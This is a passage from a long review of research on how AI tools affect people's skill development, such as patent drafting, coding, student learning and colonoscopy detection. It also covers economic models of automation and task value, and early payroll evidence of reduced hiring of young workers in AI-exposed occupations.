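But the evidence that juniors and seniors learned differently is weak. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the whole trial. According to Park, 24 of them were juniors, and only 7 of those were in the control group. With groups this small, chance could easily move the difference between their averages by 0.9 SD in either direction. The juniors could have gained as much as the seniors, or lost as much, without the trial detecting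 it. Seven people are also too few to establish how widely juniors' scores normally vary.

The same rough calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 SD for the 67 seniors, slightly more than their gain, although statistical adjustments can narrow it. The researchers had hoped for more precision, and their registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants.

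Attrition is a smaller concern. About 69% of the AI group and 67% of the control group completed the redlining task, so the tool doesn't seem to have affected how many lawyers finished. The lawyers who dropped out of the AI group could still have differed in ability from those who dropped out of the control group.

Two details of the redlining task may have favoured the AI group. An AI had written the flawed draft, so lawyers who had spent three months reading AI drafts may have recognised typical AI mistakes without becoming better at judging patents in general. The lawyers also had four hours for the second drafting task and the redlining together, so any time AI saved on drafting left its users more time for redlining. Juniors in the AI group would have had both advantages too, which makes their lack of improvement a little more worrying.

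Google employs every author except Autor and paid the trial's direct costs. Its in-house lawyers helped write the grading criteria, and the participating firms depend on it for work. Blind grading by an outside firm limits how much these ties could have affected the scores.

### Learning something new with AI

Three months of work is a long time for this research, because most experiments teach people something new in an hour or two and test them straight afterwards.

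In the BCG data science trial by Wiles and colleagues, with 573 consultants, those who had used GPT-4 did no better than the control group on later questions answered without it. Both groups may still have learned a little, since they had spent equally long on the same problems. Measuring that would have required a third group that did no data science.

After the experiment, the GPT-4 users were worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and they tended to overestimate its abilities. Perhaps they gave it credit for solutions that had needed their help.

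Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

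The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the AI users scored about a quarter lower. They saved little time, averaging about 23 minutes compared with the control group's 25, and chance could explain that difference.

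The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone, so they had practised this skill. Programmers also need it to check an AI's code.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
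| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group. The 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. So people who used AI to understand the code seem to have learned about as much as people without AI, while those who relied on it to do the work learned far less. However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway.

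The AI users had a lower average score at every level of programming experience, including seven years or more. This is consistent with the patent trial, because the senior lawyers were experts in the subject of the test, while nobody in this experiment had used Trio before.

The instructions may have made the loss larger. Participants were told to finish as quickly as they could and earned a flat $150, so they had little reason to stop and learn. Many jobs create the same pressure. Shen and Tamkin also expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people don't have to think through their questions as carefully with an agent. Consistent with that prediction, students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues understood their code less well after using an agent.

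### Students who learned less and students who learned more

The tool's design made a large difference in a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Fan summarises. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with plain GPT-4, with a tutoring version of it, or without AI, and then took an exam on their own. The tutoring version was the same model instructed to give hints instead of solutions.

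| Tool | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% better than the control group | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | No detectable difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions worked very well. The tutoring version seems to have prevented the harm, but its large advantage in practice did not lead to better exam results. The harm from the plain version was smaller than 17% may suggest. In a comparison of studies by Contractor and Reyes, it was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

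Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in an experiment described in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They gave 210 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use AI, including ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the others could not. Everyone then took a test without AI.

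Students with access to AI scored 62.6%, compared with 56.3% for those without it, a difference of 0.25 SD. On a new test a week later, they were still ahead by 3.7 percentage points. This lead is 0.20 SD in the paper's detailed results but 0.27 SD in its introduction. These figures measure the effect of having access to AI, and only about 69% of the students with access used it.

Students who had been allowed AI were also more likely to cheat on the tests, by 12.6 percentage points over a base rate of 5%. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about 40% of the immediate gain, which would leave a gain of roughly 0.15 SD without it.

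Unlike Shen and Tamkin's programmers, these students had an incentive to learn, because each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. They used AI mostly to explain concepts, and those who mainly asked for explanations or feedback scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on the first test. Those who mainly had it draft text wrote much better essays at the time, but their advantage was gone a week later, when they had to write without it.

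Students with low college grades also kept less of their gain, which fell from 0.40 SD on the first test to 0.03 SD a week later, while the gain for students with high grades grew. The experiment was too small to establish differences between such groups, but the results point in the same direction as those of the patent trial, where juniors gained more while using the tool and seniors seemed to learn more from it.

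Law students have also learned from AI. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes a randomised trial in which students who used AI early in a legal task did better at later stages without it. This appears to conflict with the view in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) that AI does most harm when it helps people before they have tried to understand a task. Perhaps the early help let the students understand the rules better, but they still had to apply them themselves.

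Evidence from ordinary use is less encouraging. Fan describes data from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests but fell on supervised ones. The data can't prove that ChatGPT caused the decline, but this is what one would expect if many students used it to get answers.

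### Doctors who may have lost a skill

These students and programmers were all learning something new. Many professionals worry about losing skills they already have. Scientific American reports that 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in an American survey had this worry.

In medicine, direct evidence of such a loss is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). One measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). The centres introduced AI that detects possible growths in the images, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

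In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If it reflects a real loss of skill, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 examinations without AI than they would have before.

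But the study was not randomised and had no control group of doctors who never got the AI. The patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from those examined before it, or detection may vary with the season. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate. They may still have had the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing things out. If so, a period without AI might restore their performance quickly.

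A study of trainees suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who first trained with AI detection to doctors who first trained without it. The AI-trained doctors later did better on measures of quality in their own colonoscopies. The study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could explain the result. But the same tool could plausibly help trainees and harm experts. Each time it marks a growth on the screen, a trainee sees another example of what to look for. An expert already knows what growths look like, so the mark only gives them a reason to search less.

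The experienced doctors seem to have got worse and the experienced lawyers better, so seniority by itself doesn't predict who benefits. The most likely reason for the difference is that the AI took over the doctors' search for growths, which was the skill the study measured. The lawyers' tool took over some of their drafting, but they were tested on reviewing, which they probably did more of once they had AI drafts to check.

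### What separates tools that teach from tools that don't

Several more trials in Fan's review help show which features matter. Liu and colleagues (2026) found in trials with 1,222 people that AI help harmed later performance without AI, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Barcaui (2025) gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while AI evaluated and guided them.

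| Trial | What the AI did | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani, plain version | Gave solutions | 17% worse |
| Bastani, tutoring version | Gave hints | No detectable difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote or explained code, as asked | 15 to 17 points worse |
| Liu | Gave solutions or hints, as asked | 0.42 SD worse |
| Barcaui | Anything the student asked | 11 points worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly explained concepts | 0.20 to 0.25 SD better |
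| Kumar | Commented on the person's own attempts | 0.98 SD better |

People did worst where the AI could do the task for them and best where it explained things or commented on their own work. This fits the idea that people learn from the work they still do. But the trials also differ in subject, age group and length, and Kumar's participants practised a skill that improves quickly with feedback. Only Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to two versions of the same model, so theirs is the best evidence that the design of the tool explains the difference in results.

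Telling people what to improve can work better than making them work everything out for themselves. In a semester-long trial with 329 students by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), which Fan also describes, the odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when AI told them what to fix as when it only asked them to reflect. Beginners often don't know how to act on a question such as "Is your argument convincing?"

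In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. They asked more often when the researchers made help cheaper. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, even though their scores with AI had suggested they would do well. They may have been weaker to begin with, but when the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for starting ability, people who did more of the reasoning themselves still improved more. Most workplace tools cost the user nothing per question, so employees don't have a price to encourage them to try a problem themselves first.

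The user's habits also seem to matter outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) studied competitive programmers, who practise in their own time but whose official ratings are based on contests. According to Fan, signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among those who used it instead of practising, but not among those who used it alongside practice. Newer programmers practised differently from earlier ones, but the paper could not establish that AI was the cause.

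Familiarity with AI may help as well. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who were already frequent AI users gained 0.50 SD on the first test and 0.77 SD on the second, while infrequent users showed no clear gain. Frequent users may have learned how to get useful explanations, but students who find AI helpful for learning are also more likely to use it often.

### When unaided skill still matters

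If AI were always available and always right, losing a skill it covers would do little harm. Few accountants need to be quick at long division, because they have calculators. Unaided skill is worth keeping when the AI may be unavailable, when someone has to check its work, and when it can't do the task.

How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often people have to work without AI. Suppose the Polish doctors' detection rate is 3 percentage points above their old rate with AI and 6 points below it without. They would find more adenomas overall if they had AI for more than two-thirds of examinations. A hospital that had it for 99% of them would do much better than before, even with less skilled doctors. The calculation changes if a single failure can be disastrous, or if every hospital loses the same system on the same day. People also don't always lose their gains when the tool is unavailable.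 During outages, customer-support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues still worked faster than they had before using AI.

Suppose an AI makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 patent drafts. A skilled lawyer who catches 80% of them lets 2 through, while a less skilled one who catches 30% lets 7 through. If a better model makes a serious mistake in only 1 draft in 100, the difference between the two lawyers falls from 5 bad drafts per 100 to half a draft. Checking is then worth less on average, but it is also harder to learn, because a junior would have to read about 100 drafts to see one serious mistake. A firm that still needs checkers could train them on drafts with deliberate mistakes, much like the one in the redlining task.

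People often learn to handle new and unusual problems by working through ordinary ones. A lawyer who can protect a new kind of invention has usually written many routine patents first. If AI writes the routine ones, juniors have to start with the cases where it fails, which are often the hardest. *The Capability Transfer* assumes that people gain expertise by practising alone on work the tool can't do. That would work well for someone who is nearly ready for such work, but poorly for a beginner. As the tools improve, the work they can't do gets further beyond a beginner's ability.

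It is also hard for people to tell how much they are learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have earned them 2.5 more correct answers out of 10, but the real gain was about 0.4. Employers who look only at finished work also struggle to tell how much people are learning. Cotton and Scholle-Cotton therefore want schools and employers to examine how people reason, through in-person exams, oral defences and reviews of their decisions. Nordqvist suggests that an employee could explain a draft, or review a prepared example before consulting the assistant. The patent trial did not test whether either practice would help people learn.

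Practice without AI has drawbacks, though. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the people who steered the agent most closely finished only a small part of the task. In medicine, it may harm patients, since a doctor who works without AI to stay in practice may miss a growth that the AI would have found. One way around this is for the doctor to search first and for the AI to then point out, before the examination ends, anything she missed. She would keep practising, get immediate feedback on her mistakes, and still have the AI's help with that patient.

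## How automating part of a job changes the value of the rest

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He meant that the remaining 10% could grow to fill the working day, with each person getting far more done. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans discusses the remark and points out that lawyers whose work is 90% automated might instead have less to do, and firms might need fewer of them.

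Most trials test a single task, but a job combines many. AI's effect on the job depends on which tasks it automates and how much the remaining tasks depend on them.

### The task model

Economists usually start from a model in Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *The Race Between Man and Machine* (2017), which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation takes tasks away from people, which lowers the demand for labour. But it also makes production cheaper, so output grows and the tasks that people still do are worth more. New tasks that people do better than machines can raise the demand for labour again.

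Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, people do 60 of them, and each task earns an equal share of the value of output.

| | Tasks done by people | Output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Machines take 10 tasks, output rises 10% | 50 | 110 | 55 |
| Machines take 10 tasks, output rises 30% | 50 | 130 | 65 |
| As in the second row, then 10 new human tasks replace 10 machine tasks | 60 | 110 | 66 |

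Automation cuts labour's share of output from 60% to 50% in the second and third rows, but total pay falls in one and rises in the other. Total pay rises only if output grows by more than 20%, so a technology that replaces people while saving little money is the worst kind for workers.

About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement*. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* explains that new work tends to pay well because few people have the expertise for it yet. But the people who get it are rarely the ones who lost the old work. For example, few of the factory workers displaced by machines became programmers.

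### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Autor and Thompson (2025) show in *Expertise* that accounting clerks and inventory clerks fared differently when computers arrived, although both did a lot of routine record-keeping. Judged by how many tasks each job lost, as in the task model, they should have fared about equally. Pay in the table is hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
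|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Their explanation is that computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work, basic bookkeeping, and left them the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, the pricing and stock calculations that had required some training, and were left mostly with counting and stocking shelves.

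This *expertise framework* assumes that people who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the other way round. It also assumes that everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that remain after automation. If software automates the hardest task, people who couldn't do that task can enter the occupation, and the competition lowers pay. If software automates the easy tasks, fewer people qualify and pay rises.

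Removing the easy tasks from a job can shut some workers out, even though the hard tasks were there before, probably because the hard tasks now fill the day. A clerk who was barely good enough at untangling accounts for an hour a day may not be worth hiring to do it for eight.

Autor and Thompson tested the framework on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They compared official lists of each occupation's tasks, made about four decades apart, and estimated the expertise each task required from the words in its description. They counted rare words from one specialised field as signs of expertise. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18% and its employment fell.

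The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more. Those that lost tasks shrank, but their pay did not fall.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because businesses want only a limited amount of bookkeeping, so they would need fewer clerks as each became more productive, even if just as many people qualified. The study covers a period before ChatGPT, so it tests the framework on earlier technology.

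The same tool can affect two jobs in opposite ways. Basic coding is a minor chore for a senior engineer but the main skill of a junior one. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to raise senior engineers' pay and lower entry-level pay, while possibly bringing more people into junior jobs. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Neil Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers, who needed a detailed knowledge of local streets until satellite navigation made it unnecessary. Wages then fell and the number of drivers rose.

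The prediction of more junior engineers doesn't fit well with Anthropic's interviews, in which companies described reduced hiring. One possible reason is that if AI writes the basic code, a senior engineer can ask for it directly and take over the junior's remaining tasks. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* calls a job a weak bundle if a firm can cheaply separate its tasks and a strong bundle if it can't. The expertise framework assumes strong bundles, so it should predict less well for weak ones.

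Firms can also combine tasks into jobs in new ways. In Gans's example, a hospital starts using AI to read scans. It could have radiologists supervise the AI as well as consult with other doctors, or it could hire a specialist to supervise the AI. Which skills earn more then depends on how the hospital divides the work, as well as on what the AI can do.

### When AI makes a task easier

AI sometimes reduces the skill a task requires while people still do it. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this *simplification* and models it alongside automation and ordinary augmentation, which makes people more productive whatever their skill. Simplification is also a form of augmentation, since people still do the task, but it helps less skilled people most.

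Lukas Althoff of Stanford and Hugo Reichardt of CREI, a research centre in Barcelona, estimated their model from the careers of Americans first surveyed in 1979. They used language models to rate how far AI could augment, automate or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%. The 90–10 ratio, which divides the pay of someone near the top of the wage scale by that of someone near the bottom, falls by 24%. If high earners made five times as much as low earners before, they would make 3.8 times as much afterwards.

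Nearly all of the narrowing comes from simplification, while automation and ordinary augmentation account for most of the rise in average pay. The occupations that grow most are often the ones whose relative wages fall most, as happened with inventory clerks. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs.

These forecasts assume that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt added adoption costs, which are higher for less skilled workers, the 90–10 ratio still fell by 15%, but the rise in average wages shrank from 28% to 0.3%. They estimated those costs from recent data on who uses AI, so if the tools become easier to use, the actual rise in wages may be somewhere between 0.3% and 28%.

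Simplification has a downside in this model too, because people build skill by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them. When AI makes the tasks easier, they learn less and average skill falls.

The forecast of lower inequality depends on AI continuing to help less skilled people most. Althoff and Reichardt cite experiments such as the customer-support study, where this clearly happened, and the BCG trial, where the evidence is much weaker. They also had no long record of people working with agents. If directing an agent well takes expertise, AI could make some tasks harder, and inequality would fall less or even rise.

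### When every task has to be done well

In many jobs, one badly done task spoils the rest. A cook who follows most of a recipe may still ruin the meal. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled such work by multiplying the quality of every task together to get the overall quality. He named the model after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation*.

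Suppose a job has five tasks, and a worker does each with a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Overall quality is the product of the five, 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If machines take over three tasks and do each with a quality of 0.99, overall quality rises to about 0.79.

The worker's remaining tasks also become more valuable. Improving one of them raises the total by the size of the improvement times the combined quality of the other four tasks, which was 0.66 before automation and is 0.87 after it. Raising one remaining task from 0.90 to 0.95 now adds 0.044 to the total instead of 0.033, a third more, because the other tasks are less likely to go wrong.

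The worker also has more time for each remaining task, which Gans and Goldfarb call the *focus* mechanism. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas works through a version in which quality has no upper limit and doubles when the worker spends twice as long. With two tasks left instead of five, each gets 2.5 times as much time. Output then rises as long as the machines do the other three tasks at more than about 54% of the worker's old quality, because 2.5 × 2.5 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54 is about 1. If quality grew only with the square root of time, the machines would need about 74%.

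A score that just counts the tasks AI can do will overstate how many workers AI displaces, because it leaves out the rising value of the tasks that remain. A management consultant may get a high score because AI can analyse data and make slides, yet benefit from having more time for clients.

But as the remaining tasks become more valuable, they also become more attractive to automate. In the example with five tasks, raising a task's quality from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.059 to the total for the first task automated, 0.071 for the third and 0.086 for the fifth. Automating the fifth also saves the worker's whole wage. Imas gives the example of a $10 million system that automates one task. The firm still needs the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but not if that task is the last one. A commenter on the article applied this to office workers, predicting that they would become more and more valuable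 until they suddenly lost that value.

For this reason, Imas is more worried about jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, than about jobs with many tasks that AI can partly do. About three million Americans drive trucks, and driving is most of the job.

A person may also lose a task that they do better than AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps and find that letting AI do several in a row can be cheapest, even when a person would do one of them better. Suppose AI handles steps one, two, four and five of an insurance claim. For a person to do step three, they would have to read the file, do the step and hand it back, which may cost more than the better result is worth. In the paper's data, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. So being better than AI at a task protects a worker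 more if the task is separate from those that AI already does.

Even when each worker becomes more valuable, the number of jobs depends on how much customers buy. Suppose ten bookkeepers serve 100 clients, and AI lets each bookkeeper serve twice as many at half the price. The firm needs 12 or 13 bookkeepers if the lower price brings its total to 250 clients, but only six if the total is 120. Employment grows only if demand rises by a larger factor than output per worker.

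### More code but few more releases

In software, AI has sped up coding much more than the other stages of production, and releases have grown far less than coding activity. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2025 with similar developers who had been active a year earlier. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by up to 180%, but releases, the finished versions published for others to use, rose by only 30%.

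Those totals combine the effects of three kinds of tool. The table gives separate results for two of them, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them.

| Change in | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Changes submitted for review | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

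The third kind, agents that work by themselves, can submit changes for review but can't publish a release.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they are becoming busier, which would exaggerate its measured effect. To estimate this bias, the researchers ran the same comparison for Docker, a programming tool without AI. Developers who adopted Docker made 23% more commits in the long run, a far smaller increase than with AI agents. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so 23% is probably an upper limit on the bias.

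The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, with zero meaning that it can't at all.

By their formula, if the amount of incoming code doubles but people spend no more effort on a stage, that stage's output rises by about 43%. With ten times as much code, it rises by about 59%, and even an unlimited supply would not raise it further. At the next stage, the gain is at most about 32%.

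The scarce human effort also becomes more valuable. Before the code doubles, 1% more effort at a stage raises that stage's output by about 0.25%, compared with about 0.73% afterwards. This resembles the multiplicative model, except that automation here not only frees time for the remaining tasks but also creates more work for them, because somebody has to review the extra code.

The researchers describe their model as highly stylised. They fitted it to autocomplete alone and assumed that every stage works the same way. It underestimates the effect of agents, probably because agents also help with later stages. As AI takes over more reviewing and testing, the gap between code written and software released may narrow.

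Another bottleneck may come after an app is released. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had no time to discover them.

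Autor's lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe how the economists Jones and Tonetti apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output. With an elasticity of 0.5, if AI made software production infinitely productive and nothing else changed, total output would rise by only about 2%.

### When machines can do every task

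Automation can make workers more valuable in these ways only if there is some task that only people can do, or that they do better or more cheaply than machines. If machines did all five tasks in the multiplicative example at a quality of 0.99 each, overall quality would be 0.95. If a person took over one task and did it at 0.9, overall quality would fall to 0.86. The expertise framework can't be used to predict pay in a fully automated job, because no tasks remain that could require expertise.

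Autor's slides describe the same change for a whole economy. As long as production needs some human work, a worker's value grows with the economy. Suppose ten people do the tasks that machines can't, and their work accounts for a fifth of an output of 100. One more person adds about 2. If better computers raise output to 1,000 and the share stays at a fifth, one more person adds about 20, even though workers are no more skilled than before.

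If machines can do those tasks too, an extra person only saves the computing power a machine would have used. If that computing power is worth 2, the person adds 2 whether the economy produces 100 or 1,000. People could still find plenty to do, but their work would make little difference to the economy, and an employer would have no reason to pay them more than the cost of the machine.

Autor and Thompson are highly confident that in 2030 most adults will still work in jobs much like today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050. AI could replace the workers in a single occupation much sooner. Those workers would then have to move to jobs where people are still needed, and their old expertise might be worth little there.

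### The Turing Trap and the reply to it

If automation can make labour worthless, one response is to build AI that works with people rather than replacing them. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) makes the best-known case for this. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's. Erik Brynjolfsson, who later worked on the customer-support study, argues that this test encouraged researchers to make imitation their goal.

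Brynjolfsson argues that a machine that copies what people do can replace them, so they lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. If the machine can't do the work without them, they can still demand a share of what they help to produce. He also thinks augmentation creates more value in the end, because it makes new things possible. In his example, as Autor and Thompson retell it, the ancient Greeks could have automated all their work and still not have had flight or penicillin.

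Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate rather than augment. He proposes removing or reversing those incentives without slowing the technology down.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, reply that automating one person's task can augment another person. Their magazine article, *Automation versus augmentation*, opens with Almon Strowger, a 19th-century undertaker who discovered that a telephone operator married to a rival was sending his customers' calls to her husband. He and his colleagues invented a switch that connected calls automatically. The switch automated the operator's task and removed an obstacle to running Strowger's business.

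Satellite navigation did much the same for people who could drive but didn't know the streets. AI may have a similar effect in medicine. If it can diagnose difficult conditions, doctors lose some of their most expert work, while nurse practitioners could take on cases that used to need a doctor. If the rules allow this, Autor and Thompson expect doctors' pay to fall and nurse practitioners' pay to rise. Refusing to build the tool because it automates diagnosis would also mean not augmenting nurse practitioners.

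The expertise framework therefore supports the reply more than it supports a general rule against automation. Automating accounting clerks' simple tasks raised the pay of the clerks who remained. Augmentation doesn't always protect pay. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, people still do a task after it is simplified, but more workers can compete for it, so an occupation's wages can fall relative to others even though no machine has replaced anyone. A tool that makes experienced workers' hardest task easy may therefore hurt their pay more than one that does their paperwork.

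People building an AI tool may not be able to tell whether it will automate work or augment it. In the software model, a developer can write code with AI's help or review code that AI has written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang note that either could produce the same productivity gain. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) goes further and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague, poorly tested and weakly supported by economic history.

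But the reply also has a weakness, because the people who gain are usually not the ones who lose. New taxi drivers got work they could not have done before, while experienced drivers earned less. In the task model, total pay can fall when automation saves little money, even if it helps some other workers. Brynjolfsson's concern about incentives is strongest in that case. If taxes or subsidies make a machine cheaper for a firm than it is for society, the firm may replace people for very little gain in output.

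The reply also only works if there is another worker to augment. If machines can do every task, there isn't one, and Brynjolfsson's warning about bargaining power applies to everyone. Aiming at augmentation would not help much by then either, since firms would be keeping people in jobs that machines could do alone. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* argues that the underlying problem is an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation. Autor and Thompson suggest giving every person a share in productive assets from birth, so that they would have some income from the machines even if nobody needed their work.

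## What has happened to hiring, jobs and pay

Experiments can measure who produces more with AI, but not whom employers still want to hire. Payroll records and reports from employers are better evidence on hiring, although they rarely show whether AI caused a change.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They rank occupations by *exposure*, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks, and divide them into fifths. Software development is among the most exposed occupations and cleaning among the least.

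| Group of workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

If young workers in exposed occupations had kept pace with other people their age, every 100 jobs they held would have become 110. Instead there were 89, which is 19% fewer. Experienced workers show no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations.

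By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13% and then 16%. Those figures can't be compared directly with the 19% because they came from a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm.

The gap comes from reduced hiring. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Reduced hiring can shrink a group quickly. Suppose a team has ten juniors, and three leave or are promoted each year. If the team hires only one junior a year, it has eight juniors after one year and six after two, without dismissing anyone.

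Such a change is easy to miss in national totals because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment rose between 2022 and 2026 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed occupations and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. These similar increases suggest a generally weaker job market rather than mass displacement by AI.

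### Could something else be the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and say they do not estimate AI's causal effect. Jobs exposed to AI differ from other jobs in many ways, and the American economy was changing in other ways around the time ChatGPT came out.

Rising interest rates are one possible explanation for the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those dates. Remote work is another possible explanation, because young people learn less on the job when their colleagues are at home, which gives employers less reason to hire them. Graduates whose education suffered during the pandemic may also have been less prepared for work.

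The next table shows how much each factor matters. It compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations in firms with records going back to 2018, so its first figure differs slightly from the 19%.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points (weakly significant) |
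| All three | 8.0 points (could be chance) |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening after rates stopped rising. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates relies on rate changes before 2020 and may fit office work poorly. The evidence on remote work is more mixed. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records, found that remote work accounted for much more of the link between AI exposure and employment.

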